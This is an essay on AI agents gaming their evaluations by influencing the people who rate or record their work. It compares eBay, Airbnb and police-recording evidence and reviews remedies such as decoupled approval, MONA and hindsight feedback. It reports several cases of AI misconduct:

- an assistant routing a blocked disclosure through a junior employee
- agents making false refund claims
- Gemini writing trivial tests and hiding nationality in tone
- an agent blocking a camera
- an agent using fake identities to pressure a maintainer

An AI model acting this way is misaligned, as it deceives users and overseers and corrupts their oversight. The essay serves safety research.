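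After the company published the result, the assistant tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It could read a discussion channel shared with other companies but couldn't post there. It then turned to a junior employee who doubted the result but was afraid of losing her job. It gave her evidence, told her how outsiders were relying on the claim, explained her options, and helped her word a question that she posted in the channel. It also warned her about the risks and said it wouldn't ask her to sacrifice her career. Lynch and colleagues saw signs of real moral conflict in its reasoning rather than calculated manipulation.

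The employee had permission to post and the assistant didn't, so the block on its messages didn't stop the information from getting out. An agent that wanted a higher score could use a person in the same way, for instance by asking a colleague to change a record that the agent couldn't edit. But this assistant wanted disclosure, and the employee wasn't scoring its work, so her post didn't change its evaluation signal. If the assistant's concern was correct, her post would have made the published safety result more accurate. The case therefore fails the three-part test, although the method of influence is relevant.

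Lynch and colleagues warn that their simulations don't estimate how often such behaviour occurs. They were searching for interesting failures and kept adjusting the scenarios against particular models, so a low rate for another model may only mean they hadn't found the version that would trigger the behaviour. Another AI system played the human characters from a detailed script. The script forbade the characters to suggest a leak, but the simulation did make outside auditors and the shared channel visible to the model. A model may also suspect it is being tested without saying so. The researchers give no rate for the coaching because they couldn't reliably score it automatically.

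In a later version of the scenario, they did measure how often models leaked confidential information themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 3 of 20 runs, six other models did once each, and the remaining six, including Opus 4.5, never did. In one run, Opus 4.7 refused to give the employee its observations for her records, saying that it would be using her to continue something it had agreed to drop. The scenario therefore doesn't force a model to recruit the employee.

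### Agents with access to email and money

MJ Rathbun could publicly pressure Shambaugh because its operator had given it a blog and an account on the site where he worked. Personal agents can reach many more people. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts their users connect.

Agents that run errands deal with people whose job includes approving requests, such as customer service staff. Suppose a user breaks a lamp and asks an agent to get a refund. The agent tells the shop that the lamp arrived broken, and an employee approves the refund. If the developer trains the agent on how many errands it completes, the refund raises its score, and the training would make similar false claims more likely.

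The user might never find out, since the agent could truthfully report that the shop had agreed to a refund, and the user would probably give it a good rating. The developer would have to read the agent's email or hear from the shop to discover what had happened.

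## What happened when people and firms did this to their own evaluators?

People's scores depended on other people's reports long before AI agents existed. Some organisations that ran such scoring systems changed the rules and measured the result. Their findings bear on whether scoring people this way leads to tampering and which changes reduce it.

### Retaliation on eBay

For years, buyers and sellers on eBay could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative after a sale, and eBay published each rating immediately. A buyer who left a negative rating therefore risked getting one in return. Many buyers also sold things on the site, so a bad rating could drive away customers.

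Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, analysed about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007 while advising eBay on its rating system. The correlation between buyers' and sellers' ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did. Some correlation is natural because a bad sale can leave both sides unhappy, but it shouldn't depend much on who rates first. Sellers also retaliated quickly. When they gave a negative rating, the median delay was 0.77 days after a negative rating from the buyer and 2.98 days after a positive one.

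Retaliation made up less than 1.2% of the cases in which both sides left ratings, but that figure understates the problem. The threat of retaliation distorted ratings more than retaliation itself did, because unhappy buyers kept quiet or waited for the seller to rate first. About 67% of rated users had a perfect record, while an earlier study estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied after 21% of sales.

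Retaliation by sellers meets part of the three-part test for tampering through people, because buyers' silence kept scores up without improving the service. It is harder to say whether sellers retaliated *because* it protected their scores. Bolton and colleagues also ran a laboratory market with 192 students, in which three bidders competed for a good and the seller then chose what quality to deliver. Payment was automatic, so sellers had nothing to complain about. Nobody could look up whether a seller had retaliated before, so retaliation couldn't deter future critics. Students still retaliated, which suggests that some sellers on eBay probably did so out of anger, even though it also protected their scores.

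The experiment's main purpose was to compare eBay's rules with two possible replacements. Each student traded under only one set of rules. The last column compares how much of the possible benefit from trade the students achieved.

| Rules | Buyers who rated | Sellers who rated | Chance of high quality from a seller with a score of 10 | Benefit from trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eBay's existing rules | 80% | 60% | about 50% | baseline |
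| Neither side sees the other's rating before giving its own | 68% | 34% | about 80% | 16% higher |
| Existing rules, plus an extra rating by the buyer that the seller can't see | 77% | 57% | about 80% | 27% higher |

Both changes made a good score more informative. Only the extra rating led to a statistically significant increase in the benefit from trade, and it did not significantly reduce the number of people who left ratings.

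eBay introduced a version of the extra rating in 2007. Buyers gave one to five stars on four questions, such as how quickly the item shipped, and eBay published only averages, so a seller couldn't tell who had complained. Some buyers used it to hide their criticism. About 15% of those who gave the lowest anonymous rating also gave the same seller a positive public one. Sellers retaliated against 0.4% of these buyers, compared with 46.8% of the buyers who left a negative public rating.

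The public ratings barely changed, however, and in May 2008 eBay went further by allowing sellers to leave only a positive rating or none. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, followed about 15,000 users through the change and measured its effect with the anonymous ratings, whose rules had stayed the same. The average rose from 4.706 to 4.764 stars. Because eBay's ratings were so bunched together, this was equivalent to moving from about the 40th percentile of sellers to the 60th.

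Ratings rose by 0.09 stars for sellers who had been below the median and by 0.03 for the rest. Sellers were no more likely to leave the site than before, so Klein and colleagues conclude that the poorly rated ones started treating buyers better. Improving was often easy, since 43% of a sample of 470 negative ratings from before the change mentioned poor communication.

Klein and colleagues had no comparison group of sellers still under the old rules, so something else could have made buyers happier in 2008. Buyers may also have become more generous because they no longer risked a bad rating themselves. But the anonymous ratings were flat until the rules changed in May 2008 and began to climb immediately afterward, so the rule change is the most likely cause.

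### A remedy that invited more retaliation

One of eBay's earlier reforms seems to have made things worse. From 2004, eBay let a buyer and a seller agree to withdraw their ratings of each other, to encourage sellers to put things right after a complaint. But a seller could also respond to a negative rating with one of their own, then offer to withdraw it if the buyer did the same. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2015), in *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets*, quote a 2007 advice column that recommended this tactic because it "gives you leverage in further negotiations".

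Bolton and colleagues looked for the tactic in 573,567 transactions from June 2007. Sellers who had answered a negative rating with one of their own asked for a withdrawal in 39% of cases, while those who had left no rating asked in 16%. The retaliating sellers seem to have been bargaining, but their requests succeeded no more often than those of sellers who hadn't retaliated. The researchers suspect that many buyers were too annoyed to give in, even when doing so would have benefited them.

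Their laboratory markets produced the same escalation. When both sides could misbehave and rate each other, the option to withdraw ratings distorted them and reduced trust. eBay dropped mutual withdrawal in 2008, partly because it exposed buyers to unwelcome contact from sellers who wanted a rating changed. In a later experiment, *Fixing Feedback Revision Rules in Online Markets*, Bolton, Breuer and colleagues found that traders gamed the system less when withdrawing a rating didn't require both sides' consent.

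A developer could easily make the same mistake with an AI agent, because letting users revise a bad rating after the agent has fixed the problem seems fair. But this also rewards an agent for persuading users to raise their ratings.

### Hidden reviews on Airbnb

In 2014, Airbnb tested a version of the blind design in a large experiment on its customers. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) reports that some hosts and guests could read each other's reviews as soon as they were written. For the others, Airbnb hid reviews until both sides had written one or the review period had ended. The analysis covered only about the first month, using trips that ended by 12 June.

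Hiding the reviews made people slightly more candid. Holtz and Fradkin (2020) found in *Tit for Tat?* that guests' average rating fell by 0.25%, or about a hundredth of a star. Reviews with negative text became 12% more common among guests and 17% more common among hosts. Yet guests gave 31% fewer one-star ratings, because they could no longer read a lukewarm review from the host and retaliate. A company that judged candor by the number of one-star ratings would therefore have wrongly concluded that reviews had become more flattering.

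Blind reviewing led guests to write about 2% more reviews and hosts about 10% more, partly because they were curious to see what the other side had written. In the eBay laboratory experiment, it had discouraged reviewing.

More importantly, Fradkin and colleagues could not show that the slightly more honest ratings made the market work any better. They found no reduction in adverse selection, which here means bad hosts or guests getting bookings because nobody can tell them from good ones.

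One possible reason is that fear of retaliation was only a small part of the problem. Holtz and Fradkin report another Airbnb experiment, in which guests who had gone many days without writing a review were randomly offered either a $25 coupon for writing one or nothing. The coupon raised the review rate by 70% and lowered the rate of five-star reviews by eight percentage points. The guests who normally stayed silent had, on average, been less happy, and hiding reviews does not address their silence.

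Ratings can also rise without any threat. On Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, they rose steadily from 2005, and by 2014 more than 80% were between 4.75 and 5 stars. Holtz and Fradkin argue that clients feel guilty about leaving a bad rating because they know it can ruin a freelancer. As bad ratings become rarer, a merely good rating starts to look bad, and clients feel guilty about leaving that too. Private feedback, which harms freelancers much less, didn't follow this pattern. High ratings alone are therefore poor evidence that the person being rated has done anything to influence the rater.

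### Cookies for students

Kindness can influence raters, as threats can. Universities use students' course ratings when they hire staff, distribute money and revise the curriculum. Hessler, Pöpping and colleagues (2018) ran a randomised trial, *Availability of cookies during an academic course session affects evaluation of teaching*, in which some students had cookies during a session and others didn't. The students with cookies rated the course more highly.

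The cookie experiment is better evidence of cause than the eBay data because the groups were assigned at random, so they should have differed only by chance and in whether they got cookies. It also separates influence from argument more clearly than most of the persuasion experiments, because handing out cookies involves no argument about the quality of the teaching.

The cookie trial covered a single course session, so it is not evidence about ratings of a whole degree. Students knew whether they had been given cookies, and some may have thought refreshments were a legitimate part of a good course. The researchers supplied the cookies, so the trial shows that a gift can change ratings, but not that teachers give gifts because their careers depend on ratings. A fair follow-up would check whether teachers whose ratings count towards promotion give more gifts than teachers whose ratings don't.

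### Crimes that never reached the record

Police officers are recorders, like the staff who log spoiled crates in the warehouse example. When the public reports a crime, an officer decides whether to record it. The total is then used to judge how well the police are doing, so fewer recorded crimes make them look more successful.

In 2014, Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, compared more than 8,000 reports from the public with police records. Its report, *Victims let down by poor crime-recording*, estimated that 19% of crimes, or over 800,000 a year, went unrecorded. The police had failed to record 33% of violent crimes and 26% of sexual offences, but only 11% of burglaries. They had also cancelled some crimes after recording them. Inspectors reviewed 3,246 of these cancellations and judged one in five to be wrong, including more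 than 200 involving rape.

Some evidence supports blaming this on targets. HMIC surveyed over 17,000 officers and staff. Of the 8,600 who said they made decisions about recording, 39% said that performance and other pressures were distorting those decisions, and several forces admitted it when shown the figure. Jeff Farrar, the chief constable who spoke for the police on crime recording, listed "target culture" among the pressures in NPCC's *Police will work to ensure that the reporting and recording of crime* (2014), a statement from the police chiefs' national body.

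But HMIC found relatively little firm evidence that anyone had put undue pressure on officers to manipulate figures, despite many allegations. It mainly blamed poor supervision and knowledge of the rules. Farrar also mentioned workload, and leaving a crime off the record saves an officer work whether or not there is a target. The survey figure is a share of staff, so it can't show how many crimes went unrecorded.

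The explanation matters for the three-part test. An officer who drops a crime to improve their own figures has tampered with the record directly, while a commander who pressures officers to drop crimes has tampered with it through people. An officer who misunderstands the rules has done neither, but the missing crime looks the same in all three cases. The audit left little doubt that the record was wrong, but it did not establish how much of the error came from the pressure to look good.

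Outside scrutiny seems to have helped. The Police Foundation's *The shifting sands of recorded crime* (2015) reports that London's Metropolitan Police recorded 40% of the violent incidents phoned in to them as crimes, and 75% two years later. That change alone would raise recorded violence by almost 90%, even if the number of assaults stayed the same.

When people who have been under-recording problems start recording them honestly, performance appears to get much worse, and whoever corrected the record may get the blame. If the warehouse staff went back to logging every spoiled crate, the logged count would jump from 30 to 80, and a manager who watched only the log might replace the agent that had told the staff to log every crate.

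HMIC essentially counted crimes again from the reports that the public had made, so it would have missed any case in which an officer had talked a victim out of making a report.

### How far the comparison goes

These cases strongly suggest that tampering with an evaluation by influencing people is not unique to AI. But they are a poor guide to how often a trained model would do it, because people and models develop this behavior in different ways.

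A seller may retaliate against a bad review out of resentment. The students who retaliated in the laboratory had no future critics to deter, so a reward for silencing critics can't explain their behavior. A model might imitate human resentment, as the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer may have done, but training will strengthen a tactic only if it increases the model's reward. People also hold back for reasons that don't apply to a model. A seller has a reputation to protect, and an officer who falsifies a record may face dismissal or prosecution. If a model misleads a customer, any legal consequences fall on the company behind it.

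The biggest difference between human sellers and chatbots is probably the amount of practice they get. The median user in Klein and colleagues' sample received 43 ratings in a year, nearly all positive. A seller with so few complaints can't learn by trial and error which reply makes a buyer back down, and has to work it out or read an advice column. A chatbot can try thousands of slightly different replies on millions of people, so its training can pick up tactics that no individual seller would notice.

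The eBay reform is an encouraging example of what happens when a tactic stops working, but it may not carry over to AI agents either. Sellers who could no longer intimidate buyers could easily answer emails and post the goods instead. A model whose task is too hard for it has no such alternative, and may find another way to influence the rater. Developers do have one advantage over eBay, because they can often choose a rater who never interacts with the agent, while eBay's buyers had to deal with the sellers they rated.

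## Can training be designed so that influencing people earns nothing?

eBay stopped sellers from silencing their critics by taking away their negative ratings. Researchers have proposed ways to train AI agents with a similar aim. The agent could still influence people, but doing so would no longer raise its score. The proposals break the link between influence and reward in different places, and each leaves some kind of influence that still pays.

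### Judging an action the agent didn't take

Normally an agent acts and a supervisor then rates the action, so an action that influences the supervisor also influences its own rating. The agent could instead describe each action and wait for a rating before taking it, much as Airbnb's blind reviews made hosts and guests submit their reviews before either could react to the other's. But the supervisor would have to be available at every step.

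Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, describe a way to get a similar effect without the wait. Each training step goes like this:

1. The agent observes the situation, s.
2. Using the same policy (its rule for choosing actions) both times, it independently picks an action to take, a, and an action to ask about, k.
3. It takes a, which may influence the supervisor.
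4. The supervisor scores k as a choice in situation s, allowing for its long-run effects.
5. The training program adjusts the policy according to k's score. Action a gets no credit or blame.

The update rule is θ_new = θ + α · d · ∇log π(k | s), where θ is the set of adjustable numbers that define the policy π, α is the size of the adjustment, and d is the score the agent observes. The last term is the direction in which changing θ makes k more likely. Ordinary training on approval uses the same rule, except that k and a are always the same action.

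Suppose a warehouse agent can either repair the cooling, which deserves a score of 6, or flatter its supervisor, which deserves 2. Flattery also adds 10 points to the next score the supervisor gives. The agent currently does each half the time.

| Action | Deserved score | Average observed score, ordinary training | Average observed score, decoupled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the cooling | 6 | 6 | 11 |
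| Flatter the supervisor | 2 | 12 | 7 |

Under ordinary training, flattery scores 6 points higher than repair. With decoupling, the agent has flattered the supervisor before half of the questions about each action, so both average scores rise by 5 points and repair keeps the 4-point lead it deserves.

The same argument holds in general. If influence adds c to the score, the expected update gains an extra term, E[c] × E[∇log π(k | s)]. The two factors separate because the agent picked a and k independently. The second factor is always zero because the action probabilities sum to one, so raising some lowers others.

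Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, the simulation in which an agent can push the blocks that store its reward. The agent collected small apples worth 1 point each and could open a door to a large apple worth 10. A program trained on the true rewards served as the supervisor.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
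| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from the blocks and still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, so the remaining tampering under decoupled approval was probably accidental. Most of the improvement came from approval with a short horizon, and the rest came from decoupling. A Q-learning version did less well. Decoupling reduced its tampering from 26% of episodes to 12%.

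The detector had caught every case of tampering by an earlier agent, but the agent trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time. That agent tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

The proof assumes that influence raises every action's score equally, an assumption that Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. They call an action "self-aggrandizing" if it raises only its own score. Persuasion could easily work this way, since an agent that gives staff a false rule may also convince the supervisor that the rule is sensible. Suppose flattery adds its 10 points only when the supervisor is asked about flattery. If the agent flatters with probability p, flattery's average score is 2 + 10p, which beats repair's 6 once p exceeds 0.4. Training would then eliminate flattery that starts out rare but reinforce flattery that is already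 common. Uesato and colleagues likewise suspect that the method can still work if the agent seldom takes such actions.

Decoupling helps even less with a chatbot's answers, because a rater has to read an answer to judge it. A flattering answer can win the rater over even if the chatbot never sends it to the user. Decoupling also makes the supervisor's job harder, because they have to imagine the results of an action that nobody took.

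### Rewarding the agent as if the user hadn't changed

A developer could instead freeze a model of a user's tastes before a recommender starts work, then reward the recommender for the clicks that the model predicts. For the simulated left-wing user described earlier, showing one right-wing post reduced expected clicks by 0.3 immediately but raised them by 0.35 at every later step. The frozen model would still predict a 0.4 chance of a click on each left-wing post, so showing the right-wing post would reduce the recommender's immediate reward without increasing its later reward.

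But people also change for reasons unrelated to their feed. Suppose the model predicts a 30% chance that a user will click on sport and a 10% chance that she will click on politics. An election then gets her interested in politics, and her real chance of clicking on it rises to 50%. The frozen model still predicts 10%, so the recommender keeps showing her sport. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that this would be poor service. Refitting the model to her recent clicks would capture her new interest, but the recommender affects those clicks, so the incentive to change her would return. The recommender can't ignore her clicks either, because it has to learn from them. Designers would need to separate the changes that a feed causes from those that would have happened anyway, which Kasirzadeh and Evans regard as an unsolved problem.

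Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a more general approach. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are an example. In a causal diagram, they cut the arrows that run from the agent's action to the delicate part, then train the agent on the reward that reaches it by the remaining routes. For a recommender, the procedure would be:

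1. Choose a default policy that the designers trust, such as recommending at random.
2. Estimate how the user's preferences would develop under that default.
3. Calculate what each possible recommendation would earn if the preferences developed in that way regardless.
4. Train the recommender on those calculated rewards.

If designers can't simulate the default policy, they can use a rule for how preferences usually drift, or assume preferences don't change. Farquhar and colleagues show that frozen user models and decoupled approval are special cases of their approach.

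They illustrate it with an agent that earns more for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point, because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short route earns 10, but a person standing beside a river is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates its rewards as if the person will stay put, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, though, it takes the short route.

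This partly answers the objection about real changes of taste, because the agent responds to a change that has already happened but has no reason to cause one. But its designers can see where the person is standing, whereas a recommender's designers can't see what a user likes and have to infer it from clicks that the recommender has affected. Beyond a single step, experiments on users also can't measure how much of an action's effect came through one particular route, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

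Farquhar and colleagues also used a simulated news site built by Krueger and colleagues, in which selection among recommenders made readers' interests change faster. They altered the selection score so that a recommender got no credit for changing those interests. Across 100 runs, interests changed more slowly, accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and training took less than 15% longer.

Readers' interests still changed because the simulated readers grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations shifted their interests somewhat. An accurate recommender shifted them faster because it showed the same topics more often. Krueger and colleagues' remedy of rotating the learners slowed the change at first but later increased it, because it made the recommenders more accurate.

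Removing the incentive therefore protects people only if they are "stable", which Farquhar and colleagues define as unlikely to be harmed by side effects. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions. But the posts that interest someone most may also be the ones that would radicalise them, in which case a recommender would radicalise them even without an incentive to do so.

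### Approving steps instead of rewarding results

Developers can also have people judge each step of a task, which is known as process-based feedback, instead of judging only the result. That alone doesn't remove the incentive to influence later judgements, because reinforcement learning normally gives each step credit for the rewards that follow it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, therefore combine it with a horizon of one step. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and works as follows:

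1. The agent takes one step, such as a single turn of a conversation.
2. An overseer judges how useful that step looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.
3. The training program reinforces the step according to its immediate reward plus the overseer's approval, and ignores all later rewards.

The agent can still learn a long plan, but only if the overseer can see how each step helps. When the warehouse agent tells staff in the morning that borderline crates need no entry, ordinary training rewards that advice for the shorter log that evening. MONA rewards the advice only if the overseer thinks, on reading it, that it will help reduce spoilage.

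Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same step-by-step rewards for both. In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. Another language model had checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, Gemini learned to write trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and its programs passed them without solving the problem. Under MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on hidden tests. The set-up was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told Gemini that it was a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

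In another experiment, Gemini rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them based on the rewritten text. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught Gemini to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA version did not do this, and scored about as well as it could have without knowing the nationality.

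In a third experiment, an agent on a simple grid pushes a box into a hole while a camera watches. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in a second box. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the published data for a neural-network version of this task. In those data, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA.

That version of MONA used perfect approval. Heath replaced it with approval from a model that had learned from examples to recognise intended behaviour and cheating. The best such agent never cheated either, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath trained it for just 1,536 steps, whereas the original training took about a million. An agent that has learned so little would be unlikely to cheat anyway, so this result doesn't show that learned approval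 is safe.

Even when MONA works, the agent can't learn a good strategy that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. In early 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, for which they thought monitoring was enough. They proposed it for future systems whose strategies people might not be able to check.

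MONA's biggest gap in preventing tampering through people is within a single step. It gives an agent no reason to set up a favourable evaluation later, but still rewards it for winning over the person judging it now. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't solve sycophancy, and that an agent still gains by making a rater expect good results. They advise designers to make each step small enough for people to evaluate accurately, though even one short answer can flatter the rater.

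The approval also must not depend on the step's actual outcome. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers scored each summary by how well a frozen model made the decision from it. Gemini again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen model responded to it. Asking outside experts to predict which steps will succeed could cause the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who consults a prediction market, where traders bet on the result. The traders might notice the hidden nationality and bet on a high score, and the overseer would then unknowingly approve the trick.

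### Waiting until the consequences are visible

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give nearly the opposite advice, which is to let raters see the consequences first. Someone who rates a chatbot's advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the chatbot can make that guess too optimistic. Their method, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, has four steps:

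1. A simulated user asks the chatbot for advice and makes a decision, such as which television to buy.
2. A language model simulates what happens next. The user might find, for example, that the television lacks the resolution they needed.
3. An evaluator who has seen the outcomes compares two such interactions.
4. The training program makes the chatbot more likely to give the kind of advice the evaluator preferred.

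If the designers keep the conversation out of the simulator's input, the chatbot can still affect what the user decides, but nothing it says can make the outcome of that decision look better. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator is useful because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said.

The researchers trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models, to give advice about shopping, restaurants and courses. A larger model played both the user and the evaluator. When the smaller models trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but users made worse decisions. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. After training with hindsight, the chatbot truthfully said that none of the options had 8K resolution.

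The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who asked fixed questions about products and received answers the models had written beforehand. They scored the benefit to each shopper as −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the shopper's needs, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
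|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the decision (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were almost equally satisfied at first, so a company that looked only at immediate ratings would have missed the difference. This is stronger evidence than the tests of decoupled approval, path-specific objectives and MONA, because real people made the decisions. But shopping suits the method unusually well, since anyone can soon check whether a television has 8K resolution. The effects of advice about a marriage or a career take years to appear and are much harder to simulate.

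People who bought nothing learned nothing more about the products, so a chatbot that talked someone out of a good purchase could still get a high rating. Liang and colleagues tried giving evaluators fuller information in their simulations, but real shoppers rarely find out what they missed.

Farquhar and colleagues criticise hindsight feedback in their paper on MONA because it rewards an agent for results that it may have arranged. Hindsight can still help when the agent can mislead people about the consequences of its advice but can't control the evidence of them. Suppose the supervisor of the warehouse agent waits until evening to rate the morning's advice. If the supervisor checks an outside inspector's count of the crates, waiting will expose the false rule. If the supervisor checks the staff's log instead, the false rule will seem to have worked, and waiting will have made the rating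 less accurate.

The language models in these experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the Llama models, are now several generations old, and Heath's 2026 follow-up used only the grid. The results may not apply to newer models, which might be better at writing a step that looks helpful to an overseer, or at finding products whose faults take longer to show.

### Which changes in a person should count?

Hindsight has another problem if the agent changes the person as well as the outcome. Someone whom a chatbot has persuaded of a conspiracy theory may later be grateful for the conversation. The designers then have to choose whether to evaluate the chatbot by the person's old judgement or the new one.

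Carroll and colleagues set out this choice in their 2024 work on changing preferences. They replace the single reward function of a standard reinforcement learning model with a family of reward functions, written R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change θ as well as the rest of the world, and the same action can score differently under different values of θ. The designers must therefore choose which θ to use when scoring each step, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to do so.

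Take Bob again, whom a single conspiracy post turns into a believer. Each post scores −100 if sceptical Bob judges it and +100 if believing Bob does. For simplicity, suppose that showing him nothing always scores 0. A system can show Bob three posts or none:

| Whose judgement counts | Score for three posts | Does the system show them? |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Yes |
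| Bob's at the end | 300 | Yes |
| Bob's at the start | −300 | No |
| Bob's as it would have been without the system | −300 | No |
| Bob's at each moment, but the system may not change him | Not allowed | No |
| Bob's at each moment, looking only one step ahead | −100 for the first post | No |
| That of whichever Bob the designers think is right | −300 or 300 | It depends |
| Every possible Bob's, and none may be worse off than without the system | −300 for sceptical Bob | No |

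Carroll and colleagues compare the first rule to recommenders that use reinforcement learning to collect clicks over time. They compare the second to standard training from human feedback, in which people judge an answer when it may already have persuaded them. Hindsight feedback also resembles the second rule if the agent has changed the person who looks back.

Most of the other rules protect Bob here but cause problems in other cases. A frozen user model follows the third rule. If Bob had already been a believer when the designers built the model, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he then began to have doubts, it would try to restore his belief. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in".

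Judging a system by someone's starting preferences doesn't even guarantee that it won't influence them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life if he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

Path-specific objectives are close to the fourth rule, which allows for changes that would have happened without the system. But under this rule, the system gets no credit for helping someone change in ways they wouldn't have managed alone, which is what a tutor or therapist is for. The rule can also lead the system to push Derek into poetry, because he would have kept longing for it without the system.

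Forbidding the system to change people at all would rule out good tutoring as well as manipulation. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues tried, this ban left the system with nothing to do. Having the system look only one step ahead protects Bob, because the first post loses 100 points, but it still encourages clickbait.

The last rule in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It permits influence if every version of the person would be at least as well off, by that version's standards, as without the system. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be made better for one version without making it worse for another. This would allow a maths tutor if every version of the student wanted to know more maths. But if two versions disagree as sharply as the two Bobs, doing nothing may be the only policy that passes.

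A better formula might not help, because the same scores can describe welcome influence. Suppose the system instead encourages Bob to go running, and he hates the first run but loves the later ones. Every score in the table could stay the same, yet many people who would object to the conspiracy posts would be glad of the running. Someone therefore has to judge which kinds of change are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues reach this conclusion even though they assume that designers know exactly what each version of the person wants, which real designers don't.

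They are still cautiously optimistic, since people often help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences should count. But if doing nothing is the only policy that every version of a user would accept, they suggest that developers should consider whether to build the system at all.

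## How could overseers detect a signal that has been corrupted through people?

None of these training designs removes every reward for influencing people, so developers also need ways to detect that influence. Ordinary security checks won't help much, because the warehouse's sensors and database still work after the agent has talked the staff out of logging borderline crates.

The agent's messages may look harmless too. In Lynch and colleagues' simulation, the assistant that coached a hesitant employee told her that a link to the evidence might soon stop working and that her question would fit naturally into an outside discussion. Each message could be ordinary help. An agent can also pose as several people. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) cites an incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute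 about an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5. During a security test, the agent used fake identities to pressure an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code. Anyone reading such messages one at a time could mistake them for the views of separate people.

### Counting the crates again

The most direct check is to compare the signal with the verdict of a held-out evaluator, a judge whom the agent could not influence and whose verdict plays no part in its training. For the warehouse, the evaluator could be an outside inspector who opens a random sample of crates.

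The inspector should sample the crates that the staff logged as sound, because that is where the unreported spoilage is. The log lists 30 of the 1,000 crates as spoiled, but 80 really spoiled, so the other 50 are among the 970 logged as sound. A random sample of 100 of those 970 should contain about five spoiled crates (100 × 50/970 ≈ 5.2), and the chance that it contains none is below 1%.

Finding five would suggest that about 5% of the 970 crates are bad, which would put total spoilage at about 79. With a sample this small, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 140, so the inspector would know that the log is wrong but not by how much.

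The re-check has to be blind for both the staff and the inspector. If the staff know which crates the inspector will open, they can log those crates more carefully than the rest. An inspector who sees the log or hears the agent's advice before checking the crates may adopt the same false rule about borderline crates.

Studying the log more closely is a poor substitute for opening crates, because a log that leaves out borderline crates could look just like the log of a good month. *SciCheck* (2026), a paper on verifying records of neural-network training, tested detectors against a cheat that extended a genuine record with invented figures that varied about as much as real ones do. Three detectors that used only the submitted figures rated a fabricated record as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper therefore uses random spot-checks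 of ten segments. If a share s of a record is false, ten random picks all miss it with probability (1 − s)^10, or about 11% when a fifth is false.

A wrong log doesn't prove that the agent caused the error, since the staff may have missed crates before it arrived. To find out, managers could randomly assign some staff to work with the agent and others without it, then have the inspector sample crates from both groups. Suppose the inspector finds five bad crates among 100 from the agent's group and none among 100 from the other. If the agent made no difference, all five would still come from the same group about 6% of the time. With 200 crates from each group and ten bad ones in total, that chance falls to about 0.2%.

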